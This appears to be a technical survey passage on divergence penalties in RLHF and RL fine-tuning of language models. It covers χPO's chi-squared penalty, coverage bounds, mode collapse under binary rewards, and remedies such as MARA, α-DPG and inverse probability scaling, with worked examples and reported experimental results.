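C(π) = Σ_y π(y) · π(y) / π_ref(y)

This coefficient is the average of t(y) under π, and it equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. It is 1 for the reference policy. In the example, it is 1.43 for a policy that always answers A and 20 for one that always answers C.

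The coefficient matters because it limits how far reward errors can spread. Let e(y) be the error in the estimated reward of y, and let ε be its root mean square under the reference, where the data are. Under another policy, the average size of the error is

Σ_y π(y) · |e(y)| = Σ_y π_ref(y) · t(y) · |e(y)| ≤ √C(π) · ε

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If ε is 0.1, a policy that always answers C can misjudge its own reward by 0.45. (Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the full proof compares errors on pairs of answers, but the step is the same.)

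If C instead has a reference probability of one in a million, the coverage coefficient of always answering C, which measures the developer's ignorance about that policy, rises from 20 to a million. The bound on the policy's error becomes 100, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 2. Its reverse KL grows with the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, so it rises only from 3.0 to 13.8. At β = 0.1, the reverse KL penalty is therefore 1.4 units of reward, less than the 2 units that C appears to earn, while the chi-squared penalty is about 50,000.

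A chi-squared penalty can limit the effect of reward error whatever policy the optimiser picks. The policy's estimated reward may exceed its true reward by √C · ε, but the penalty subtracts about β · C/2, and the difference can never exceed ε²/(2β). Reinforcement learning theorists call this pessimism, meaning that the learner rates an answer lower the less the data reveal about it.

### χPO: one extra term in the loss

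To get a usable loss, Huang and colleagues add the two penalties together, with f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 + t · log t. The chi-squared part supplies the caution, and the KL part keeps every probability above zero. The derivative is t + log t, so their method, χPO, replaces each log ratio in DPO with

φ(t) = t + log t

The rest of DPO is unchanged, except that χPO also clips the gap between the two implied rewards at twice the largest possible reward.

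In the DPO example, the policy is (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). With β = 1 and a rater who prefers C to A, the implied reward gap under DPO is 1.34. χPO adds each response's ratio to the reference to the log of that ratio, which gives 3 + 1.10 for C and 0.79 − 0.24 for A. The gap is then 3.55, well above the true gap of 2. DPO would therefore raise C further, while χPO, given enough raters, would lower it. The χPO optimum at β = 1 is about (0.57, 0.33, 0.10), closer to the reference than under either penalty alone.

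This optimum can be written using the inverse of φ, which is W(exp(z)), where W is the Lambert function (the inverse of x · exp(x)), but λ again needs a numerical search. With rewards between 0 and R, the policy can multiply an answer's reference probability by at most roughly 1 + R/β, up to a constant, whereas the reverse KL allows exp(R/β). For R = 2 and β = 0.1, these expressions equal 21 and about 485 million.

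Huang and colleagues give an example in which the choice of divergence decides the outcome. The reference policy assigns probability 1/2 to a safe answer, 1/(2n) to each of two rare answers, and the rest to a bad answer. The safe answer has reward 1/2, the bad answer 0, one rare answer 1 and the other 0. The learner has to find out which rare answer is the good one from n comparisons. With n = 1,000, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. If the learner then guesses wrong, at β = 0.032 DPO's policy gives the worthless rare answer more than 99.9% of the time, while χPO's policy gives it less than 1% of the time and otherwise gives the safe answer.

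A larger β would mostly fix DPO's failure in this example. With β at its best value, about 0.145, DPO falls short of the safe answer's reward by 0.03, compared with 0.004 for χPO at β = 0.032. An appendix to the paper gives a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every β. The paper also proves that adding an imitation loss to DPO, as several other groups have proposed, does not fix the problem for general policy classes.

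### What the guarantee promises

The main theorem compares the learned policy with any other policy π′. With high probability, the learned policy's true expected reward falls short of that of π′ by at most the sum of three terms, here without constants:

√(C(π′) · L / n) + β · C(π′) + L / (β · n)

where n is the number of comparisons and L is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The second term is the cost of caution and grows with β. The third is the damage from trusting a wrong reward, and it shrinks as β grows. With the best β, matching π′ to within ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to C(π′)/ε².

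The bound for χPO depends only on the coverage of π′, so poor data on answers that π′ does not give does no harm. Known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. Because the reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 1, χPO should never end up much worse than the reference.

The theorem requires that the network can represent the optimal policy under the mixed penalty, that the rewards implied by its policies are bounded, and that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry assumption introduces a hidden factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β depends on C(π′), which is unknown in advance. A β chosen without knowing C(π′) still works, but the number of comparisons needed then grows with the square of C(π′).

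### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a supervised fine-tuned Pythia-1B model. GPT-4o judged each model's summaries against a baseline. The figures are win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
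| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO are practically tied at DPO's usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass over the data. With longer training or a smaller β, DPO's performance collapses while χPO's drops much less, as the theory predicts. Part of this difference comes from comparing the methods at the same β, where χPO has a second penalty and its policies stayed closer to the reference. The experiment is evidence that χPO tolerates bad settings, but comparing each method at its best setting gives hardly any evidence that χPO reaches higher quality.

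### A theorem in favour of KL

At about the same time, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that the KL penalty reduces the number of scored answers a learner needs to get its policy within ε of the best J. When ε is small, a number proportional to 1/(β · ε) is enough, whereas earlier analyses gave a number proportional to 1/ε², the same as without a penalty. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out constants, that is 1,000 answers instead of 10,000.

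The gain comes from the same property that makes logarithmic regret possible: a small reward error lowers J only by roughly its square, divided by β. The average squared error shrinks as 1/n. Without the penalty, the shortfall can be as large as the error itself, which shrinks only as 1/√n. There is also a matching lower bound: in general, every method needs at least the smaller of 1/(β · ε) and 1/ε² samples, again ignoring constants. The penalty therefore brings no advantage until ε is smaller than β.

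Their method has two stages:

1. Draw answers from the reference, have them scored, fit a reward and compute the tilted distribution for it.
2. Draw more answers from that tilted policy, fit the reward again on all the data, and output the new tilted distribution.

The first stage needs about D²/β² answers, and this number does not rise as the developer asks for a smaller ε. D² is a different coverage coefficient. It is based on the squared disagreement between two candidate reward functions on one answer, divided by their average squared disagreement under the reference. D² is the largest value of this ratio over all answers and all pairs of candidate reward functions. If the reward of one answer gives no information about the reward of another, D² is one over the smallest reference probability, which is 20 in the example and a million when C has probability one in a million. If the reward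 depends on a few shared features, D² can be as small as the number of features.

KL can be both too weak and a help because the two papers measure error on different objectives. Zhao and colleagues count a policy as good if its reward minus its KL penalty is high, so at a fixed β they do not require it to match a policy far from the reference, whereas Huang and colleagues count only the true reward. A policy within ε of the best J is guaranteed to earn at least the reward of π′ minus β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) minus ε. To reduce the KL term to ε, the developer has to set β at about ε divided by that KL, but then 1/(β · ε) becomes KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)/ε² and the faster rate is lost.

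They also assume different data. The two-stage learner can collect new answers from its own improved policy, but it needs a reference whose data determine the reward of every answer. χPO is limited to a fixed dataset, but it needs good coverage only of the policy the developer wants to match. Zhao and colleagues' later work on logarithmic regret drops the coverage assumption for a learner that can keep collecting data, because such a learner can deliberately try answers whose rewards are uncertain.

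Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, compare both penalties on a fixed dataset of scored answers, judging each policy on its own penalised objective. Under the reverse KL, the dataset need only cover the optimal policy to achieve the 1/ε rate, provided that the learner subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from its reward estimates. They also prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to how poorly the dataset covers that policy. Under chi-squared, the same rate requires neither the allowance nor any coverage condition.

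The difference comes from the curvature of f, which is 1 everywhere for chi-squared and 1/t for the reverse KL, where it falls as an answer's probability rises above its reference value. In simulations with two possible answers, and in a test on images of handwritten digits, the shortfall under KL depended on the reference's coverage, while under chi-squared this dependence was absent or soon disappeared. The chi-squared optimum stays so close to the reference that the learner seldom needs to know the rewards of rare good answers, so this result does not make chi-squared better at finding them.

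### Forward KL in reasoning training

Researchers who train with verifiable rewards usually worry about losing good answers, and this has led them towards the forward KL. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame the reverse KL for much of the decline in pass@k after such training. Their method samples eight answers per question from the initial model and separates out the questions it nearly always gets right, meaning at least six or seven out of eight, depending on the model. On those questions, the model trains only to stay close to the initial model, using forward KL or JS divergence, while on the rest it trains for reward with no penalty.

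With the forward KL, this second part amounts to supervised training on the model's own stored correct answers. It needs no reference model in memory, and Li and colleagues compare it to rehearsal. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on SQL queries. Bird is the benchmark the model was trained for, and Spider is another SQL benchmark. The last column averages pass@k, with k from 8 to 64, over six mathematics benchmarks not used in training.

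| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS divergence | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird itself, forward and reverse KL performed almost identically, and neither restored the initial model's pass@16. The differences were large on Spider and in mathematics, where reverse KL did no better than using no penalty, and sometimes did worse. When the models were trained on mathematics instead, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 65.4 to 70.4 with forward KL and to 68.0 with reverse KL. Every method lowered Llama's average, but forward KL lowered it least.

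Li and colleagues attribute this to the "mode-seeking" reverse KL, which they argue drives the policy towards a single solution. But the exact optimum under the reverse KL multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers to a question by the same factor. The same holds for any penalty with a strictly convex f, because the general condition requires answers with equal rewards to have equal values of f′, and therefore the same probability ratio to the reference policy. The forward KL is therefore no better at preserving the relative probabilities of correct answers.

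A likelier explanation is how training estimates the two penalties. It normally estimates the reverse KL from the current policy's answers, so a solution that the policy has stopped giving no longer contributes to the estimate. It estimates the forward KL from the initial model's answers, so such a solution still contributes, however rare it has become under the policy. It also matters that the method Li and colleagues prefer applies the reward and the penalty to different questions. When they applied both losses to all the data, with JS divergence as the penalty, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, above the initial model, but accuracy on a single attempt fell to 57.4, below plain GRPO. Because the preferred method splits the questions, the formulas for the optimum do not describe its result.

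GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that with weak regularisation and equal verifiable rewards, both directions of KL tend to define a concentrated target distribution, so a policy that loses diversity may be optimising its objective correctly. They changed the objective to spread probability over the good answers, which improved diversity with either direction of KL. Without this change, both directions failed to do so.

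In a mathematics experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL worked better than the forward KL, probably because the forward KL kept the policy's entropy higher than was useful for the task.

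## Rewards that only say right or wrong

When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is the policy's success rate, and all correct answers are rewarded equally. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines how this affects training. Without a KL penalty, the objective does not favour producing many different correct answers over repeating one.

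A KL penalty breaks the tie. The tilting factor is exp(1/β) for every correct answer and 1 for every wrong one, so as β shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference conditioned on correctness:

π_c(y) = π_ref(y) / μ₀ for correct answers, and 0 for wrong ones

where μ₀ is the reference's own success rate. Suppose that B and C are correct and A is wrong in the running example, with reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for A, B and C. Then μ₀ is 0.30 and π_c is (0, 0.83, 0.17).

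The penalty selects this policy because, for any policy π that is always correct,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_c) − log μ₀

The last term is the same for all of these policies, and the first is zero only at π_c. The conditioned reference is therefore the always-correct policy closest to the reference. This assumes the reference is sometimes right. If μ₀ is zero, every answer in the reference's support gets zero reward, and the optimum is the reference itself.

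### From β to a success rate

For most rewards, finding the success rate or KL of the optimum requires a sum over all answers. With rewards of 0 and 1, the sum has only two parts:

Z = (1 − μ₀) + μ₀ · exp(1/β)

The optimal policy's success rate μ is the second part divided by Z, and its failure rate is the first part divided by Z. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of success:

μ / (1 − μ) = [μ₀ / (1 − μ₀)] · exp(1/β)

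Taking logarithms and solving for β gives the link that Dymetman recommends to developers:

1/β = log(μ / (1 − μ)) + log((1 − μ₀) / μ₀)

The optimum therefore raises the log odds of success by exactly 1/β, whatever the prompt. Its KL from the reference also depends only on the two success rates, because the odds within the correct answers, and within the wrong ones, do not change:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = μ · log(μ / μ₀) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ) / (1 − μ₀))

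This cost rises with μ, but it never exceeds −log μ₀, the KL of the conditioned reference.

| Reference's success rate | β for a success rate of 0.9 | KL at that β | Upper limit of the KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | infinite | 0 | 0.11 |

The limit applies to the optimal policies only. In the running example it is 1.20 nats, while always answering C costs 3.00.

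Dymetman argues that developers should choose the target success rate μ and calculate β from it, since the same β gives different success rates with a weak and a strong reference. They can estimate the reference's own success rate, μ₀, by running the verifier on a batch of its answers. The early practice of adjusting β to reach a KL target, which Lambert describes, does much the same for a single prompt, because the KL target and μ determine each other. Choosing β for a whole training set is harder because μ₀ varies between prompts. At β = 0.25, the optimum succeeds 86% of the time on a prompt with μ₀ = 0.1, but only 5% of the time on one with μ₀ = 0.001.

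### Why the limit cannot be the target

Although the optimum at small β is almost the conditioned reference π_c, minimising KL(π ‖ π_c) directly does not work. π_c assigns zero probability to wrong responses, while a softmax policy assigns every response some probability. The reverse KL is therefore infinite for every softmax policy and cannot be used to rank them. A truncated reference causes the same problem.

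Even the tilted distributions have an infinite reverse KL from π_c at every positive β, but they converge to π_c by other measures. The total variation distance between the two is the tilted policy's failure rate, 1 − μ, and the forward KL, KL(π_c ‖ π*), is −log μ. Both are about 0.01 when the success rate is 99%.

A very small β can make the objective favour a repetitive policy over a varied one that makes slightly more errors. The objective multiplies differences in KL by β, so it hardly distinguishes one correct policy from another, but a difference in success rate still counts in full. For example, one policy might always answer C, while another keeps B and C in their reference proportions but is wrong 3% of the time. The varied policy scores higher at β = 0.1 (0.866 against 0.700), but the repetitive one scores higher at β = 0.01 (0.970 against 0.960). An unrestricted policy could remove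 the errors and stay varied, but a network may be unable to do both.

### A policy class that is too small

Dymetman built a case of this kind that is small enough to compute exactly. Each answer is three tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of three, so there are 27 possible answers. The verifier accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The reference conditions each token on all the earlier ones and produces an accepted answer about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Its third token cannot depend directly on the first, so it cannot represent the reference conditioned on acceptance. Dymetman ran gradient ascent on the objective at various values of β.

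| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The entropy was about 3.1 near the reference, and the conditioned reference has an entropy of about 2.0. Six of the nine correct sequences, which together have 49% of the conditioned reference's probability, were left with almost no probability. The bigram class contains better approximations of the conditioned reference. The closest Dymetman found has a total variation distance of about 0.37 from it, compared with 0.67 for the trained policy at small β. Eight randomly generated references gave the same pattern.

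These closer approximations to the conditioned reference are not necessarily more useful to a developer who wants correct answers. The bigram policy with the smallest forward KL from that reference is right only 39% of the time, hardly more often than the untrained reference.

A fairer comparison is with other bigram policies that are always right. One of them draws the first token at random and then copies it twice, which gives 000, 111 and 222. When these three sequences keep their reference proportions, the policy has a lower KL divergence from the reference than one that only produces 000, so its objective value is higher at every positive β. A softmax model can approximate this policy arbitrarily closely. The limited policy class therefore explains why training lost six sequences, but the further drop from three to one happened because gradient ascent failed to find the best policy in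 the class.

Dymetman saw a similar failure even with a model that can represent the conditioned reference. Training from the reference still collapsed at small β, because the reward pushed the model so strongly towards correct answers early on. Starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially.

### Collapse in the target itself

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse to the optimal policy itself rather than to the search for it. They want a target distribution that gives every high-reward answer a high probability. Their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, is the first version of the conference paper by GX-Chen et al.

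The tilted distribution falls short of this in two ways. Answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds at every β, so C stays a fifth as likely as B. When rewards differ even slightly, a small β exaggerates the difference. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

By this standard, a reference policy with full support does not protect against mode collapse. Juneja and colleagues say that a KL penalty with such a reference prevents it, but they prove only that every answer keeps a probability above zero, which could be as small as 10⁻⁴⁰.

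GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a simulated vocabulary of 100 tokens. One group of good tokens had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference policy. According to the formula, the policy should switch from favouring the first group to favouring the second at β = 0.132. The trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, consistent with the formula.

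### MARA: paying extra for rare good answers

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the optimum treats all good answers alike. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks an anchor z, the good answer that the reference finds most likely. Every good answer y then receives

r′(y) = r(z) + β · log(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

while other rewards stay the same. The extra term cancels the reference's preference exactly, so all good answers end up with the same probability. In the example B is the anchor, and C's reward rises to 1 + β · log 5, which is 2.61 at β = 1 and 1.16 at β = 0.1. The optimal policy is (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) at β = 1 and practically (0, 0.50, 0.50) at β = 0.1. In training, the algorithm chooses the anchor from the current batch of answers.

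In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary reward, all but one run collapsed to a single number, across several values of β and random seeds. With MARA, the model in many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers almost equally often.

Gains on harder tasks were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative questions with one reward model and scored its answers with another. MARA scored 1.45 with the reverse KL and 1.60 with the forward KL, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.1. It averaged 4.1 and 4.6 distinct answers per question, respectively, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the untrained model. A measure of diversity in meaning did not improve.

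On a drug-design task, MARA raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 with the same number of evaluations, and it needed slightly fewer evaluations to find the first hundred. Broader measures of chemical diversity stayed about the same.

Giving every good answer the same probability is risky for long text. Many strings that end in the right result contain nonsense along the way, and MARA gives them a larger bonus the less likely the reference is to write them. At the exact optimum, such strings would take most of the probability because there are so many of them, much as meaningless text did when Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. MARA probably avoids this in practice because a model that starts out fluent rarely samples such strings.

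### Where the two diagnoses differ

Dymetman treats the conditioned reference as ideal, because it is always right and keeps the reference's variety. GX-Chen and colleagues would call the same distribution collapsed if the reference strongly favoured one correct answer. Their standard is clearly right when the task is to pick a random integer. For mathematical proofs, the reference's probabilities indicate which approaches are natural, and a developer may want to keep them.

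The two accounts also imply different odds between equally good answers after training. If the target causes the collapse, the trained policy should keep the reference policy's odds. If a limited network or the optimiser causes it, the odds should be more lopsided than the reference policy's.

The evidence on loss of variety mostly favours the second account. In the integer task, most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the reference policy, but a few evidently settled on 2, even though the optimum cannot favour the less likely of two equally rewarded answers. The losses in pass@k after reasoning training also support this account, because the exact optimum cannot lower pass@k on the training questions. GX-Chen and colleagues are right, though, that perfect optimisation would not spread probability evenly across answers if the reference policy does not.

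Rewards in a right-or-wrong task can also become unequal again when the network is limited. Suppose a model knows two methods for a problem, uses them equally often, and succeeds 90% of the time with one and 80% with the other. An unrestricted policy at small β removes the failed attempts from both and uses the better method 53% of the time. A real model may be able to choose the method but not predict which attempts will fail. The methods then have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and the optimal policy uses the better one 92% of the time at β = 0.04 and over 99.99% at β = 0.01.

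*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* analyses whole strategies and proves that a fixed KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty cannot prevent concentration on one strategy once the gap between the two highest average rewards is large enough relative to β. In its experiments, GRPO's accuracy also fell abruptly late in training, both with either penalty and without one.

### Aiming at the conditioned reference with another divergence

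Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, with Dymetman among them, keep the conditioned reference as the target and change the measure of distance. Like Li and colleagues, they blame the reverse KL for the loss of variety. Their method, α-DPG, minimises an α-divergence, which for α between 0 and 1 is

D_α(π, π_c) = [1 − Σ_y π(y)^α · π_c(y)^(1−α)] / (α(1 − α))

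It approaches the forward KL, KL(π_c ‖ π), as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. It stays finite for every α below 1, even though π_c has zeros. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that it splits into two parts:

D_α(π, π_c) = (1 − μ^α) / (α(1 − α)) + μ^α · D_α(π_+, π_c)

where μ is the policy's success rate and π_+ is the policy conditioned on its own correct answers. The first part penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises the wrong proportions among correct ones. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit and the second does not, so training increasingly ignores variety.

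One policy is wrong 30% of the time but keeps B and C in their reference proportions, while another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives C a probability of only 0.5%. In the limit α = 0, their divergences are 0.36 and 0.45, so the first policy is closer to the target. At α = 0.9, the divergences are 3.05 and 0.37, so the second is much closer.

In training, each sampled answer receives a reward of

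(π_c(y) / π(y))^(1−α) − 1

which the researchers cap at 10 because the method is unstable at small α without a cap. A wrong answer gets −1. A correct answer gets more if the policy has come to give it too rarely. For the second policy above, C's reward is 10 at α = 0, where it reaches the cap, 4.8 at α = 0.5 and only 0.004 at α = 0.999. With α that close to 1, practically all correct answers earn the same, and the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty.

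Computing π_c requires the reference policy's success rate on each problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate this rate from the four answers per problem already sampled during training. Estimating it from 128 answers brought no clear benefit.

The method was tested on Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs automatically. The 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT was trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on 200 others. The last column below is the entropy of the proof commands each model used.

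| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Entropy of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 | 2.81 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 1.64 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 2.67 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 2.13 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 2.65 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 2.34 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 2.04 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 1.57 |

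Changing α moves the model fairly smoothly between accuracy on one attempt and coverage over many. α = 0.96 looks best, since it nearly matches the accuracy of GRPO without a penalty and loses almost none of the original coverage. But each problem counts for half a percentage point, so at pass@256, α = 0.25 solves only four more problems than the untrained model and three more than GRPO with β = 0.1. Moving from α = 0.96 to 0.97 also lowers pass@256 to 81.5, which suggests the results are quite noisy.

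The experiment is also weak evidence against the reverse KL itself. GRPO with β = 0 has no KL penalty, so its target is not a tilted distribution. GRPO with β = 0.1 does have a tilted target, and it performs much like α-DPG at low α. Reaching that target exactly would multiply the odds of success on each training problem by about 22,000, so a test success rate of 60.7% suggests that training stopped very far from it.

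Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the divergence matters because it changes the best policy the network can represent or because it changes the path of training. They propose testing this by raising α gradually. If the path matters, a model that starts with a low α should keep more of its variety.

### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give an account based entirely on the path. They study gradient ascent on expected reward, in continuous time, for a softmax policy that chooses directly among outcomes. The log odds between two outcomes i and j then change at the rate

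d/dt log(π(i) / π(j)) = π(i) · a(i) − π(j) · a(j)

where a(i) is the reward of i minus the policy's average reward. Each outcome's own probability multiplies its push, so of two equally good outcomes, the more common one grows faster.

In the running example, without a penalty, B and C both start with a = 0.7. Their pushes are 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 and 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, so the gap between B and C widens even though both are correct.

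| Success rate during training | B | C | Odds of B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (the reference) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.855 | 0.045 | 19 |
| 99% | 0.974 | 0.016 | 61 |

The tilted distribution with a 90% success rate would be (0.10, 0.75, 0.15). Training reaches the same success rate with less than a third as much probability on C. The formula for the optimum cannot explain this extra lopsidedness.

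With rewards of 0 and 1, the divergence slows down, although Sinha and colleagues describe it as exponential. As the success rate approaches 1, a(i) approaches zero for every correct answer, and the odds grow only tenfold each time the failure rate falls a hundredfold. At any positive β, the unique optimum for an unrestricted policy has the reference's odds, so Sinha and colleagues are too pessimistic in this case when they say that a KL penalty merely opposes the collapse. However, the force that restores those odds is proportional to β, so at a small β restoring them may take far longer than anyone trains.

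The correction divides an outcome's reward by its current probability, which is held constant when computing the gradient. The probability then cancels, and training converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, every correct outcome gets the same probability, which gives (0, 0.50, 0.50) in the example.

The corrected update is the same as gradient ascent on Σ_y r(y) · log π(y). For rewards of 0 and 1, it therefore minimises the forward KL from an even spread over the correct outcomes. α-DPG at α = 0 also minimises a forward KL, but from the conditioned reference, so it keeps the reference's relative odds among correct outcomes. MARA shares the even spread but keeps the standard objective. Adding a KL penalty to inverse probability scaling gives a unique solution between the even spread and the reference, about (0.19, 0.50, 0.32) at β = 1, but this solution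 has no simple formula.

The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group of sampled answers. In a group of eight with two As, five Bs and one C, B's reward becomes 1/0.625 = 1.6 and C's becomes 1/0.125 = 8. The group average is 2, so training now pushes B down even though it is correct, and pushes C up strongly.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid whose reward has several equally good regions. On the two-dimensional grid, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, as did FlowRL, a method meant to match the distribution of rewards. IPS-GRPO covered all four regions and reduced the distance from the reward-proportional distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. They also report less collapse on a hypothesis-generation benchmark and in molecular design.

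For long answers, the result depends on what counts as an outcome. If each sampled proof counts as a separate outcome, the proofs in a group usually all differ, so each has the same frequency and the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number. If the outcome is the final number in a mathematics problem, all correct solutions have the same outcome, so the scaling cannot favour a rare line of reasoning over a common one. The method can preserve variety only where there are different correct outcomes that recur within a group.

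## Several penalties, several references and reference resets

A developer may want the policy to stay close to more than one model. For example, two existing assistants might each have strengths worth keeping, or the policy might have to stay near the initial model overall and near its own latest version at each update. If every penalty is a reverse KL, the optimal policy is still unique and has a closed form.

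### Folding several penalties into one

With references π_1 to π_K, each with its own coefficient, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β_1 · KL(π ‖ π_1) − … − β_K · KL(π ‖ π_K)

Let S be the sum of the coefficients and w_i = β_i / S the share of reference i. Every divergence contains the term log π(y), so the penalties add up to

S · Σ_y π(y) · [ log π(y) − w_1 · log π_1(y) − … − w_K · log π_K(y) ]

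The terms after log π(y) are minus the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean of the references' probabilities. These means rarely add up to one, so call their sum F and divide by it:

π_G(y) = π_1(y)^w_1 · … · π_K(y)^w_K / F

The total penalty is then S · KL(π ‖ π_G) − S · log F. Only the first part depends on the policy, so this is the single-penalty problem again, with π_G as the reference and S as the coefficient:

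π*(y) = π_1(y)^w_1 · … · π_K(y)^w_K · exp(r(y)/S) / Z

In the running example, A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose a second reference has the reverse probabilities, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, and both coefficients are 0.5. The geometric means are 0.187, 0.25 and 0.187, so F = 0.624 and π_G is (0.30, 0.40, 0.30). B has the highest probability under π_G because neither reference assigns it a very low probability. The optimal policy is (0.083, 0.302, 0.615), compared with (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) for the first reference alone at β = 1.

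F equals 1 if the references are identical and is smaller otherwise, so −S · log F is a penalty for the difference between them. It adds the same amount, 0.47 here, to every policy's total penalty.

An answer has positive probability under π_G only if every reference gives it positive probability, so the optimum's support is the intersection of the references' supports. A reference that gives an answer zero probability rules it out, however small that reference's coefficient. Suppose the usual reference has a coefficient of 1 and a second one has 0.001. The optimal policy never answers C if the second reference gives C zero probability, but a probability of one in a million lowers C's weight by only about 1%.

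### Coverage with several references

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi et al., 2025) proved that this geometric mean is the exact solution. Earlier work had maximised a lower bound on the objective, which leads to a harmonic mean of the references, (0.21, 0.57, 0.21) in the example. The harmonic mean gives less probability than the geometric mean to answers the references disagree on. Forward KL penalties lead to the ordinary average, (0.375, 0.25, 0.375), so an answer stays possible if any reference can give it.

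They also studied how well a developer can do with a reward fitted to n comparisons between answers drawn from π_G. Their coverage assumption is that the ratio π(y)/π_G(y) stays below a constant M for every policy π within some fixed KL divergence of π_G. This is weaker than requiring the bound for every possible policy, and it suits a method that keeps the policy near its reference.

A second reference can improve coverage. For a policy that always answers C, the ratio is 20 under the first reference, 1.4 under the second and 3.3 under π_G. In general, the bound for π_G is at most the weighted geometric mean of the bounds for the individual references, so a reference that often gives an answer can partly make up for one that rarely does. But if one reference gives the answer zero probability, the ratio under π_G is infinite.

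Under this assumption, the shortfall on the penalised objective shrinks as 1/n and the shortfall in true reward as 1/√n, the same rates as with one reference. But the constants are very large. With rewards up to 2 and S = 1, the first bound is about 1.5 million times M/n, before a further logarithmic factor. It supports the rate of improvement but is too loose to be useful for a dataset of ordinary size.

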